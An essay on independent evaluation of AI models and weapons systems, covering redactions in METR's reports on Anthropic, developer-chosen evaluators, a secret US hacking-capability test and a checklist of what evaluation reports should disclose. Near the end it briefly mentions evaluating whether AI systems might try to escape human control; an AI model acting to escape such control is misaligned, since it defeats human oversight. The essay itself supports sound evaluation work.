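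Anthropic's terms are clearly better on paper, but even narrow redactions can remove much of the important evidence. In METR's first report under those terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative in order to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. The redactions were hard to avoid because evidence about how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research also reveals how Anthropic does that research.

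Redactions can be less extensive than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside four developers, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination when it likes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture earns money when its clients trust AI enough to adopt it, though it may still evaluate models very well.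 Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

### A government test with secret benchmarks

A government tester could avoid the problem of developers choosing their own examiners, but the American programme for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary and largely secret. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House finished the framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc reports.

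The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Agencies measure a model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks. If the model passes a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation wants those judgements checked by research centres that work for the government and don't depend on developers' money.

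No public version of the framework is known. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train models on published questions and some questions may describe real attacks. There is less reason to hide who took part, how many models crossed the threshold, or what happens to a model that crosses it.

### What a report has to disclose

An outsider who wants to judge an event needs six things from the report on it:

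1. The criteria for success and the date on which the organisers fixed them.
2. The configuration tested, including the software version and, for an AI model, the safeguards and scaffold.
3. Every attempt, including failures and cancellations, with a reason for each one excluded.
4. Any outside help, such as repairs by the manufacturer or a person who steps in when an AI agent gets stuck.
5. The known departures from real use, and whether each made the task easier or harder.
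6. Who could choose the testers, delay the report or change its text, and what they changed.

The criteria have to include the rules for counting. The Army fixed the Sergeant York's pass mark in advance, but the evaluators still disagreed about those rules.

Reports often don't list the changes made to their text. GAO showed the Pentagon a draft of its 2026 audit and incorporated technical comments "where appropriate", without listing them in its letter. This is normal and probably harmless, but readers can't check what changed. METR (2026) did better with its review of an Anthropic risk report. It published both the original and the updated version, with an appendix on the differences.

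DOT&E's memo on the Wasp demonstration covers configuration, attempts, outside help and differences from real use well, and its author was independent of the F-35 programme. It is weakest on criteria, because neither the Marines' daily schedule nor DOT&E's estimate of the required availability was an agreed pass mark.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 also clearly describes the test configuration and how the tests differed from real use, and it gives the number of attempts for important tests. It is weaker on criteria, because Anthropic decided how to treat one alarming result only after seeing it. The larger weakness is that Anthropic ran most of the tests, judged the results and wrote the card.

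### When disclosure helps an adversary

Most items on the list describe how the testers worked, not how to defeat the system, so a report can disclose that a contractor repaired a radar twice during a trial without naming the frequency that jams it. Some of the information is still useful to an enemy. For example, a government may plan an attack differently if it knows that only half of a rival's fighters can fly on a typical day.

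Secrecy also hides faults from people who might insist on repairs. In 1986 Congress added live-fire tests to DOT&E's duties, following allegations that the Army had misled it about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Members of Congress can still see restricted reports, but they have limited time and staff, and often learn what to ask from journalists and outside analysts.

Delaying publication is easier to justify than permanent secrecy when a fault can be fixed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same chance. But the delay should have an end date, or a company could postpone a bad report by never finishing the repair. If the model is already in use, its users bear the risk during the delay.

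Another option is to give the full evidence to a trusted group. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders also have to trust the committee, because it is part of the foundation's own board.

This kind of trust works better where experts agree on how to test. People can rely on an inspector's certificate for a lift without seeing the measurements, because engineers know what a safe lift requires. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Two competent evaluators could see the same records and disagree, so outsiders need the evidence as well as the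 verdict. GAO could challenge the Army's claims about the Patriot because its auditors could examine the documents behind them. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't check most of the evidence that mattered.
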